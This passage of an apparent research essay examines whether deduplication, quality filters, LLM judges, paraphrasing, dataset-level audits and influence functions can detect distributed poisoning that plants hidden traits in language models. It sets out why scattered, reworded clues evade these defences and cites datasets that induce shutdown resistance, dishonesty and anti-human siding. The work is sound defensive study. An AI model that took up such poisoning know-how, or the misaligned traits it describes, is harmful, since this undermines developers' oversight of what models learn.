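Apart from the toy transformers, every model in these size comparisons came out before 2026. The claim that larger models infer latent facts better rests mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The claim that larger models learn more from the same amount of poisoned data rests on open models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and on Gemma 3 from 2025. Bowen and colleagues did poison leading commercial models of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias, but only the smaller GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor to a moderate degree.

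Researchers have mainly had newer models read the datasets rather than training the models on them. Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, both from 2026, predict the side effects of training on the datasets, but the largest model they trained on them had 14 billion parameters. None of the experiments described here planted a trait in a 2026 frontier model through scattered clues. Ye and colleagues describe the closest case, an accident in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after Anthropic had released the model.

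## Do deduplication and quality filters remove the pieces?

Before training a model, developers discard much of the text they collect. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a paper on training a small open model, reports that one round of filtering kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate documents. These filters are meant to remove copies and bad writing, and any protection against poisoning is a by-product. Whether they would remove the pieces of a distributed poison depends on the criteria each filter uses.

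### Finding copies

The simplest deduplication method is exact matching. A program turns each document into a short code, called a hash, and treats documents with the same hash as identical. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open collection of three trillion tokens, reports three rounds of exact matching. The first matched web addresses and removed 53.2% of documents, the second matched whole documents and removed 14.9% of the rest, and the third removed 18.7% of paragraphs.

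Changing a single letter gives a document a different hash, so developers also look for shorter passages that match. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a method that deletes any run of at least 50 tokens that appears word for word in more than one document. The method is based on the premise that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless someone has copied. It misses documents that express the same idea in different words.

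MinHash finds documents that are nearly identical. It treats a document as a set of n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so the program first gives each document a short signature. It uses a hash function to assign each n-gram in the document a random-looking number and keeps the smallest. Two documents get the same smallest number only if they share the n-gram that produced it. Each distinct n-gram across the two documents is equally likely to be that n-gram, so the numbers match with probability s. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the smallest numbers form the signature.

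As Leskovec (2025) explains in lecture slides for a Stanford course on data mining, the program then divides each signature into b bands of r numbers. It picks out two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability sʳ, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With r = 5 and b = 20, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match in any given band with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The chance that they match in none of the 20 bands is about 0.0004, so the program almost always catches the pair. At a similarity of 0.3, it catches the pair about 5% of the time.

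*FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual web dataset, uses five-word n-grams with r = 8 and b = 14, so documents must be more alike to count as duplicates.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, r = 5 and b = 20 | Chance of a match, r = 8 and b = 14 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

Two texts must be nearly identical to reach a similarity of 0.8. A 50-word text contains 46 five-word n-grams, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 41 of 51 different n-grams, a similarity of 0.80. Changing three words, well apart, lowers the similarity to 0.51. MinHash is therefore good at finding reposted articles and mirrored websites, but it will usually miss a text that someone has thoroughly reworded.

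Embedding-based deduplication can catch reworded copies. A neural network turns each document into a vector, with similar vectors for documents with similar meanings, and the developer removes documents whose vectors are too close together. The survey *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) lists this method and a related clustering method alongside MinHash.

The pieces of a distributed poison are not usually rewordings of each other. One might mention a childhood on a farm and another a taste for a certain composer, and the only connection is that both facts are true of the same person. A similarity threshold loose enough to match these documents would also match many innocent pages about farms and music.

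### Finding bad text

The crudest quality filters are fixed rules. Those in *L20-Edu-135M* reject very short texts, repeated lines and n-grams, boilerplate, and texts with few letters, many digits or few different words. Such rules might well remove the clues from *Connecting the Dots*, since a single coin flip is short and a table of function values is mostly digits. An ordinary paragraph about someone's childhood has none of the features these rules reject.

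Other filters use perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Random characters have a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish documents from their pretraining experiments, and that a toxicity filter might catch some of the documents about harmful requests. They expect their false comparisons of products and rivers to get past most filters, because these are written in plain English and contain no stray web code. They did not test these predictions. They also point out that filters may not cover every source, since OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

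A quality classifier is a model trained to score documents. A language model can also score them if the developer gives it a document and a question. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, used a 32-billion-parameter model to rate documents for educational quality and toxicity. Such a model can interpret the meaning of a document, so it might recognise a clue if asked to look for one. But a well-written page of true facts about a town should do well on both ratings.

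### What open pipelines use

Recent open projects combine these methods in similar ways. *K2-V2* (2025) reports running MinHash with 13-word n-grams over 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The *Olmo 3* (2025) pipeline removes exact copies, then near-copies found with MinHash, then long repeated passages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, describes filtering with fixed rules and a learned quality classifier, then running MinHash with the same settings as *FineWeb2*.

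The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a final check after exact matching and MinHash. The program counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. If that number is small enough, it keeps only the document from the preferred source. The developers accept that the pipeline will sometimes remove documents that aren't duplicates, because they want it to be fast and to miss few copies.

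Developers were already removing near-copies when they built GPT-3, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024). None of the steps above tests for what different documents imply together, but commercial laboratories may run checks they haven't published.

Some projects also favour documents that have been copied. *FineWeb2* keeps one document from each group of near-copies, but later repeats some documents based on how much they were duplicated. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a document as better if several independently filtered datasets kept it. A piece that spread widely across the web might therefore get more weight in training.

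### Why the pieces get through

A quality filter scores one document at a time, so the limit on single-document tests described earlier applies to it. Deduplication compares documents, but only for similarity, and the most useful pieces differ from each other because each adds new evidence about the latent fact. For example, two distances to City 50337 help locate it because they are measured from different places.

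Deduplication stops an attacker from making a model see one clue a thousand times by publishing it a thousand times. This matters because models learn from repetition, even though copies add no new information. *Tucano 2 Cool* quotes an earlier finding that models trained on deduplicated data reproduce memorised text ten times less often. *K2-V2* describes removing near-copies and then choosing which material to repeat, so the developers, rather than the number of copies online, determined how often the model saw a document.

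An attacker would therefore have to write many different documents, and quality filters would remove some of them. If pieces were as likely to survive as the average candidate in *L20-Edu-135M*, about 16,300 would have to reach the filter for 5,000 to get through. That makes an attack more work but doesn't prevent it, and well-written pieces would probably survive more often than average.

### Filters against a hidden preference

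*Phantom Transfer* tests filters designed to catch poison. Its datasets contain short answers written by a model that favoured a chosen target. The results show how these filters perform when almost every example looks harmless, but they don't apply directly to clues that work through their meaning, because the signal in the answers is mostly in their wording.

The first filter looks for words that are unusually common. For each word w, it calculates

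ratio(w) = f(w, suspected) / [f(w, reference) + 1/|reference|]

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, and the small added term prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would remove about 5% of a clean dataset.

The second filter is a judge based on GPT-5.1-mini. It reads up to 1,000 examples, describes any suspicious theme it finds, and then checks each example in the dataset against that description.

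The researchers also tested an informed version of each filter. The informed word filter compares the poisoned answers with clean answers to the same kind of request, so the poison is the main difference between the two datasets. The informed judge gets a full description of the target and the method. The table shows the true positive rates for poisoned answers written by Gemma-3.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
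|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word filter | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Informed word filter | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Informed judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither did much better than removing examples at random. The word filter mostly flagged features such as code formatting. The informed judge did flag some real hints, such as a party list that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags.

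The informed judge's detection rates are low partly because of how the researchers built the datasets. They had already run GPT-5.1-mini over every answer three times, with an explanation of the attack, and discarded anything it rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The defence ran the same model once more over what was left. The test shows that the remaining answers still carry the preference, but not that a judge would miss 94% of the poison in an unfiltered dataset.

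To test how models behave after training on the filtered data, the researchers trained four student models on each of the four datasets, 16 runs for every defence. As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random, and the average success rate was 56%. The average was 52% after the basic word filter, 53% after the informed word filter, 53% after the basic judge and 48% after the informed judge. Models trained on clean data averaged 0.25%.

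The researchers also tried five other filters on a smaller scale. Four of them turn each example into a vector and look for outliers or suspicious groups. The fifth is a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same poisons, which no real defender would have. The table shows the share of answers that name the target under these filters and the main defences, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the student.

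| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Informed word filter | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Informed judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Activation Clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral Signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation Forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
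| Classifier trained on the poisons | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |

The trained classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, the target it recognised best. But it sorted only 40% of test examples correctly into the five classes (clean data and the four poisons), compared with 20% for guessing. It also left only 4,266 to 11,965 examples per target, so the smaller training set may explain part of the classifier's effect.

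### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing changes every answer instead of trying to find the poisoned ones. The researchers had GPT-5.1-mini reword the answers, then trained on the new versions. The rates fell by more than the researchers' word "marginal" suggests. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. Across all 16 runs, the average fell from 56% to 36%, and 15 runs had a lower rate than the control.

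The exception was the United Kingdom with GPT-4.1 Mini, where the rate rose from 36% to 52%. This rise may be chance, because each rate comes from about 50 questions and the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. The fall for Reagan is far too large to explain this way. On a looser measure that also accepts Ireland as an answer, the rate for the United Kingdom fell from 52% to 40%.

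A model trained on paraphrased data still named the target in 36% of its answers. It had clearly learned the preference, so the researchers are right that paraphrasing doesn't stop the attack. The conditional version, in which the model shows a preference for Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned, also survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge.

Clues that work through their meaning should survive paraphrasing better than this, because a reworded clue is still evidence. A developer who trained on several rewordings of each document, as Treutlein and colleagues did, might even strengthen a distributed poison.

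### Knowing the target

The same filters did much better on datasets whose signal is in their meaning. *Phantom Transfer* tests the informed versions on two datasets by Betley and colleagues, and the basic versions on an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word. It also tests an informed judge that uses the stronger GPT-5 on reconstructions of two attacks by Davies and colleagues, which encode information in harmless-looking answers.

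| Dataset | Version tested | Poison found by word filter | Poison found by judge | Clean data flagged by judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoor with a trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Hitler persona | Informed | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two encoded attacks | Informed | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The Hitler dataset is the closest thing here to a distributed poison, and both informed filters caught all of it. To build a clean dataset for comparison, the researchers used rules about features such as answer tags and dates to remove poison from the datasets by Betley and colleagues. The word filter may have picked up features like these instead of the biography. It found nothing in the dishes dataset, where only an understanding of what the examples had in common helped.

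A judge can therefore pick out harmless-looking clues if it is told what they point to. Checking whether each fact fits Hitler is much easier than working out whom a stray fact might describe. *Phantom Transfer* doesn't report how the basic judge did on either dataset, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The same information helped very little against the preferences for Reagan and the others, because most of the answers contained nothing about the target.

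A real defender doesn't know the target but could guess. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.07% of clean documents, as it did with the Hitler data, searching a corpus of 10 billion documents for one target would remove about 7 million clean ones, a negligible share. Searching for 1,000 targets would remove about half the corpus if the mistakes for different targets were independent, and it would take 10 trillion judgements unless one prompt could cover many targets. Such a search is more practical for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, or for a short list of targets such as notorious dictators and companies with an obvious motive.

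The judge in these tests still looked at one example at a time. A defender who doesn't know the target could instead ask what the whole dataset might teach a model, which the next section covers. The researchers didn't formally test human reviewers, though they say the samples looked harmless to them.

### Rewriting with harmless examples

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (May 2026) proposed a stronger form of paraphrasing, which they call "open-book" rewriting. For each training example, a program retrieves similar examples from a collection known to be harmless. A language model then rewrites the original with those examples in its prompt, and the developer trains only on the rewritten version.

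They tested it on five kinds of backdoor in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are averages over the four models. The second column of results covers a poison without a trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 training examples were malicious. It shows how often models then complied with harmful requests.

| Defence | Backdoors | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
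| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction only | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Before poisoning, the models complied with 13.1% of the harmful requests on average, so even the best defence left them less safe than they had been.

Plain paraphrasing worked fairly well against backdoors but barely worked against the poison without a trigger, and in the two Llama models it didn't reduce compliance at all. A likely reason is that rewording can break up a trigger phrase, but a harmful answer is still harmful when reworded. Open-book rewriting did better because the retrieved examples gave the rewriter something harmless to imitate.

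In one fine-tuning test, open-book rewriting increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote an ordinary instruction dataset this way, average scores on seven benchmarks stayed the same in one model and rose by up to 2.4 points in the others. Rewriting pretraining data would be far more demanding, since the main dataset for *Olmo 3* contains 5.9 trillion tokens.

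Halloran and Bhatt also prove, within a simple model of the rewriter, that adding harmless examples to its prompt always makes a harmless result more likely. But each piece of a distributed poison is already harmless, so a rewriter could behave as the theorem predicts and still preserve every clue.

Their experiments don't cover that case, because every poison they tested used triggers or openly harmful content, and they leave subtler patterns without triggers to future work. Open-book rewriting might still weaken a distributed poison if it replaced unusual details, such as a birthplace or a favourite composer, with more typical ones. But it would then also remove true details from unpoisoned documents, and a developer who wants a model to know facts about the world needs to keep most of those.

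## Can the effect be predicted by examining the whole dataset?

Before training, a developer could try to predict how the whole dataset would change the model, instead of judging documents one at a time. This would help against accidents as well as attacks, because ordinary training data can also have unintended effects.

### An accident at Anthropic

According to Ye and colleagues, the business-skills data that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest looked like ordinary training data, and the effect was discovered only after release. They cite the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is Anthropic's report on how it tested that model.

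Anthropic left that part of the training, which had also covered how to deal with hostile agents, out of Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, notes that honesty improved but that the new model did somewhat worse in adversarial situations, such as when someone hides instructions in the material it reads. He thinks the missing training is the likely cause.

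The effect in this case was accidental, and the developer missed it before release despite having every reason to look for problems. A deliberate effect could be missed too. The case also shows why it's useful to know which examples are responsible, because a developer who knows only that a dataset is harmful may have to give up its benefits to avoid the harm.

### A collection of datasets with hidden effects

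Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a method of prediction properly. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to produce 6,575 more, most with about 150 prompts and answers. Each dataset had one of eight target behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
- treating drink-driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
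- losing composure under criticism
- steering people towards academic careers
- siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity

One of the datasets consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress. A model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

The researchers measured three properties of each dataset. Elicitation is how strongly the dataset produces the behaviour. They fine-tuned a model M on dataset D, asked it between 75 and 96 test questions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed behaviour B:

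E_B(M_D) = average of J_B(x, y) over the test questions x and the model's answers y

A dataset counted only if its score was above the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour.

Naturalness is how closely a dataset resembles real fine-tuning data. The researchers had a version of GPT-5.6 pick the more realistic dataset from each pair, then turned the results into chess-style ratings. Many of the datasets rated as high as a sample from Tulu 3, a real open collection. The well-known insecure-code dataset rated far lower.

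Surprise measures how badly AI readers, which the researchers call auditors, predict the behaviour. In the open-ended test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole dataset and listed up to four likely side effects, and the surprise score was one minus the score of its best guess. In the multiple-choice test, three versions of GPT-5.6 each chose from the eight behaviours, and the surprise score was the share that chose wrongly.

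The open-ended test is closer to a real defender's position, since the auditor didn't know what to look for. The auditor's best guess fully matched the target behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. The match was weak or ambiguous for 25% and absent for 19%. That is a fairly good result, given that the datasets were selected partly to fool AI judges.

These datasets resemble a distributed poison because the effect comes from the whole set and each example looks harmless. But they need not contain a latent fact. A set of recipes and household tips contains nothing about drink-driving, so predicting its effect requires knowledge of how models generalise. A set of biographical clues points to a particular person, so its effect may be easier to predict than these results suggest.

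### How well people and models predicted the effects

To compare people with AI auditors, the experimenters showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers. Each participant read eight of them and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Participants also read a ninth dataset that openly displayed one of the behaviours, as an attention check. Four people failed the check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

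After the study, the organisers found that all 64 datasets produced at least one behaviour besides their target. They therefore counted a guess as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset produced, which raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to about 50%. The table shows the scores under both methods. The last row, calculated from the published figures, shows the score for someone who gives the same answer every time.

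| Who predicted | Named the target behaviour | Named any behaviour the dataset produced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 12.5% | at least 67% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier model in the comparison, scored 86% partly because, when it didn't name the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets happened to produce. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. The stricter score can't be raised this way, and on that score the model was right nearly three times as often as the researchers.

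The researchers beat random guessing by 8 points on the stricter score and 13 on the looser one, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. They saw ten examples at first and opened the full set in only 35% of trials, so a professional reviewer with more time might do better. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were right.

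The researchers were least accurate on the most natural datasets, the kind an attacker would want. They scored 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets and only 7 points above on the most natural third. They also scored 27 points above chance on the datasets where the open-ended auditor did best, but only 8 points above where it did worst. People and AI models therefore tend to miss the same datasets, so adding a human reviewer to an AI one may catch fewer extra cases than a developer would hope.

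Unlike real reviewers, the participants also knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was one of eight. Apart from the attention check, all the datasets came from the collection, so the study can't show how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm about clean data.

### Effects that come in groups and sometimes disappear

Ye and colleagues later released an extended collection with 18 behaviours. They fine-tuned a fresh model on each of 540 datasets from the collection and tested it for all 18 behaviours. Only 66% of the datasets produced their target behaviour strongly enough to qualify again, and most of those that failed had weak effects to begin with. Of the datasets that qualified again, 96% also produced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four others.

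Some of these effects may come from fine-tuning in general. The original threshold compared each model only with its own state before training, and the researchers found that ordinary data was enough to push some behaviours past it. For the extended collection, they fine-tuned 40 models on random samples from Tulu 3 and required each dataset to score more than three standard deviations above the average of those models. The original 6,575 datasets did not have to pass this test, so some of them may have little effect beyond that of ordinary data.

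Of the multiple-choice auditors' answers that were marked wrong on the 540 datasets, 28% named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. When the researchers counted those answers as correct, the share of datasets that all three auditors missed fell from 44% to 28%.

Most of the original datasets also work on other models, though this depends on the behaviour. For the nineteenth-century persona, 85% of the datasets worked on all five of the other models tested, compared with 55% for drink-driving. A developer could therefore train a small model on the data and test it before training a large one. This test would miss any inference that only the large model can make, and it would be least reliable for the best-hidden datasets. It would also reveal only the behaviours the developer thought to test.

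### Averaging a dataset's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that requires neither a reviewer nor any training. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied steering vectors in Gemma.) They run each training example through the untrained model and record the activations at its last token, which they treat as a summary of the example. They then average these over all n examples, separately for each layer l:

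h_f⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Next they ask the untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations a⁽ˡ⁾ as it answers:

ã⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + α h_f⁽ˡ⁾

The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. The prediction is the share of all test answers that show the trait.

The idea fits the finding that fine-tuning on narrow data often does little more than add a constant steering vector. If so, the average of the data's activations might roughly approximate that vector. But the average also includes everything else the examples share, such as format and length, and the method doesn't subtract any of it.

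Wang and colleagues tested the method on data that looked harmless but favoured a target. The panda data consisted of number lists. The data for the other targets consisted of short answers to ordinary requests, like those in *Phantom Transfer*. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training on poisoned data | After training on normal data |
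|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 13.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 9.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted an increase but badly underestimated it. A developer might have dismissed the predicted rise to 22%, when the actual effect was nearly total. The method similarly underestimated the effect for pandas with Qwen2.5-32B, predicting a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

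The prediction for New York was wrong in direction as well as size, since the model's preference for New York fell instead of rising. Fine-tuning on normal data also cut the preference almost to zero, so most of the fall probably came from fine-tuning itself. The preference was slightly higher after poisoned data than after normal data, so the method may have correctly detected that the poison raised it, but missed a much larger drop that the poison didn't cause.

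The choice of α makes even the successes hard to judge. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe in an appendix as the strongest push that left the model coherent. In a test on the Reagan data with only four examples, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1 and 17.6% at α = 2, but zero at α = 3 because the model was producing nonsense. A developer who doesn't know the answer in advance would need a fixed rule for choosing α that works on models and traits not used to tune it.

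The researchers also treated small changes as no change, using a threshold that varied between models and tasks. They did this for the results after training as well as the predictions, so several figures in the last column equal those before training. The method predicted no rise for any target on normal data, but because of the threshold, this is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in practice.

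In a separate test, Wang and colleagues predicted how often a model would give unsafe answers to attack prompts after fine-tuning. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.8%. Harmless instructions with no safety content raised it to 44.9% (predicted 52.1%), secure code to 47.9% (predicted 45.1%), and insecure code to 45.4% (predicted 44.9%). The method correctly predicted a rise each time. But the differences are small, and secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code, so it's unclear what property of the data was responsible.

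The method's main advantages are that it is faster than training and detects a signal that a keyword search and a GPT-4o reviewer both missed. Predicting the panda preference in Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds on one graphics chip, compared with 2,519 seconds for training. The reviewer found nothing in the same data, even though GPT-4o had been told the target and how such preferences spread. The method also seems to need very little data, since four examples were enough to predict the right direction for Reagan. The researchers note that this is partly because every example in the dataset was poisoned, and they leave mixtures of poisoned and normal data to future work.

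### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Developers often finish a model's training with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use these pairs to predict what a model will learn, and they do so without choosing a target in advance.

They first run both answers through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They group features that often appear together into broader concepts, and group the training pairs by what their answers are about. For each pair i and concept m, they calculate

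uᵢₘ = average over the features in m of (1 if the feature is active in the preferred answer) − (1 if it is active in the rejected answer)

A positive value means that the preferred answer contains more of the concept. They then compare each group of pairs k with all the others:

Δₖₘ = average of uᵢₘ inside group k − average of uᵢₘ outside it

The subtraction matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, so they contain more of almost everything. The researchers discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data, and rank the rest by size. The highest-ranked results show which concepts are most strongly associated with preferred or rejected answers, and on which subjects.

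They applied this to Dolci, an open preference dataset, and found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data, its safety score fell, as the method had predicted. A version that groups the pairs by prompt led them to two tendencies, one to go along with users' speculative physics and one to add links to answers on sensitive topics. Nobody had planted these effects, and the researchers did not have to name them before the search, so this method is the closest of those here to what a defender needs.

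Across all concepts, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For the version that groups by prompt, R² was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues think it was lower because such groups often make up about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. If so, many of the errors were predictions of changes that didn't noticeably occur. But a high R² across many concepts doesn't guarantee that the method would find one hidden trait.

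The researchers also tested what to do about an unwanted concept once a developer has found it. They planted traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the data at each of two training stages. One remedy was to subtract a score for the concept, s, from the reward r that guides training:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where λ sets the size of the correction. This and two other remedies substantially reduced the traits. Deleting the individual tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which no particular word carries. The poisoned answers displayed the traits openly, and the researchers built the detector from labelled examples, so this part of the work is about removing a known trait and not about discovering a hidden one.

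The approach would be harder to use against a distributed poison for two reasons. First, a web page has no rejected version to compare it with, so the defender would need some other standard for what ordinary text on the subject looks like. Second, the model's features for the concept have to activate when it reads a single document. A fact about someone's favourite composer will activate features for music, but it may not activate any connected with the person.

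### A mixed corpus with an unknown target

All these methods work best when the poison makes up much of the data. Suppose that k of the N documents in a corpus are pieces. The average activation is then

h = h_clean + (k/N)(h_pieces − h_clean)

Even if the defender knew h_clean exactly, the average would still contain random error. If the pieces differ from ordinary documents by d standard deviations in some direction, the shift they cause is about kd/√N times as large as that error. Increasing α doesn't help, because it magnifies the error along with the shift.

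If d = 1, 2,500 pieces in a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples produce a shift about 11 times the error, which is easy to detect if the defender knows where to look. In the 260-billion-token corpus from earlier, 5,000 pieces would sit among about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. For the same d, the shift would be about 0.3 times the error, too small for any analysis of the average to reveal reliably.

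A reviewer who reads the corpus in batches has a similar problem. Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler when its prompt contained about six harmless facts about him, so a capable auditor shown those facts together would probably recognise him. But in random batches of 1,000 documents, only about one batch in 52 would contain such a fact, and hardly any would contain two.

The developer therefore has to divide the corpus into groups in which the pieces are concentrated. If the pieces share a label, the developer can group documents by it. If a group of a million documents contained all 5,000 pieces, the shift would be five times the random error. Grouping by subject could make the shift harder to detect. If the pieces describe a person's childhood, diet and taste in music, they will end up in different groups. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 groups of 260,000 documents, each group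 would contain five pieces, and the shift would be only a hundredth of the random error.

Even with well-chosen groups, an auditor would raise many false alarms. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 groups, ten of them poisoned. Suppose the auditor flags 5% of the clean groups and 56% of the poisoned ones, which is how often Claude Opus 4.8 gave at least a partly correct answer in the open-ended test. The auditor would then flag about 5,000 clean groups and six poisoned ones. The 5% is an assumption, but future studies could measure the actual rate by including clean datasets.

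The developer could then examine the flagged groups by training small models on them or by averaging their activations. Either check requires a list of traits to test for. At 450 seconds per trait for each group, testing 5,000 groups for 100 traits by averaging would take about 62,500 hours on a single chip. Large laboratories could do that, but they would still miss any trait not on the list. The developer would also have to compare the results with those for ordinary data on the same subjects, since ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour too.

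Predicting the effect from the whole dataset is more practical for fine-tuning data than for web text. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and a developer who buys or downloads data from several suppliers can test each supplier's data separately before combining it. Web text could be grouped by site or user account, but an attacker can spread the poisoned documents across many of these.

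## Can the responsible documents be found after training?

Tests of a finished model may reveal a trait that the developer did not intend, such as an unexplained fondness for one politician. Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to the trait. This is hard with a distributed poison because each document contributes so little. Attribution may still work on groups of documents if the developer can group the poisoned ones together.

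### Influence functions

The most reliable way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it, but doing that for every document takes too much compute. An easier alternative is to use an influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one document had slightly more weight in training.

Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents. Giving one document, z, a little extra weight ε means minimising

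(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z. Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer that praises the politician. The influence of z is the rate at which φ changes as ε increases from zero:

influence(z) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ*), is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives how fast that loss would rise as each weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the documents. It measures how sharply that loss curves upwards around θ*, and its inverse shrinks the effect of z in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. The remaining term, ∇φ(θ*), gives how fast the behaviour changes with each weight. A positive influence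 means that counting z more heavily in training would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in the behaviour is −influence(z)/N.

In the simplest case, the model is a single weight θ that estimates the average of N numbers, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Then H is 1 and the gradient is θ* − x. If φ is the estimate itself, the influence of x is x − θ*. With 1,000 numbers that average 50, the formula predicts that removing an 80 lowers the estimate by 0.03, which is almost exactly right.

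The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, a common method, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. A cruder method ignores the Hessian and measures how closely the document's gradient lines up with the gradient of the behaviour. Real training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum, which breaks an assumption behind the formula. Researchers therefore test the scores by removing high-scoring examples, retraining the model and measuring the behaviour again.

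### When each effect is below the noise

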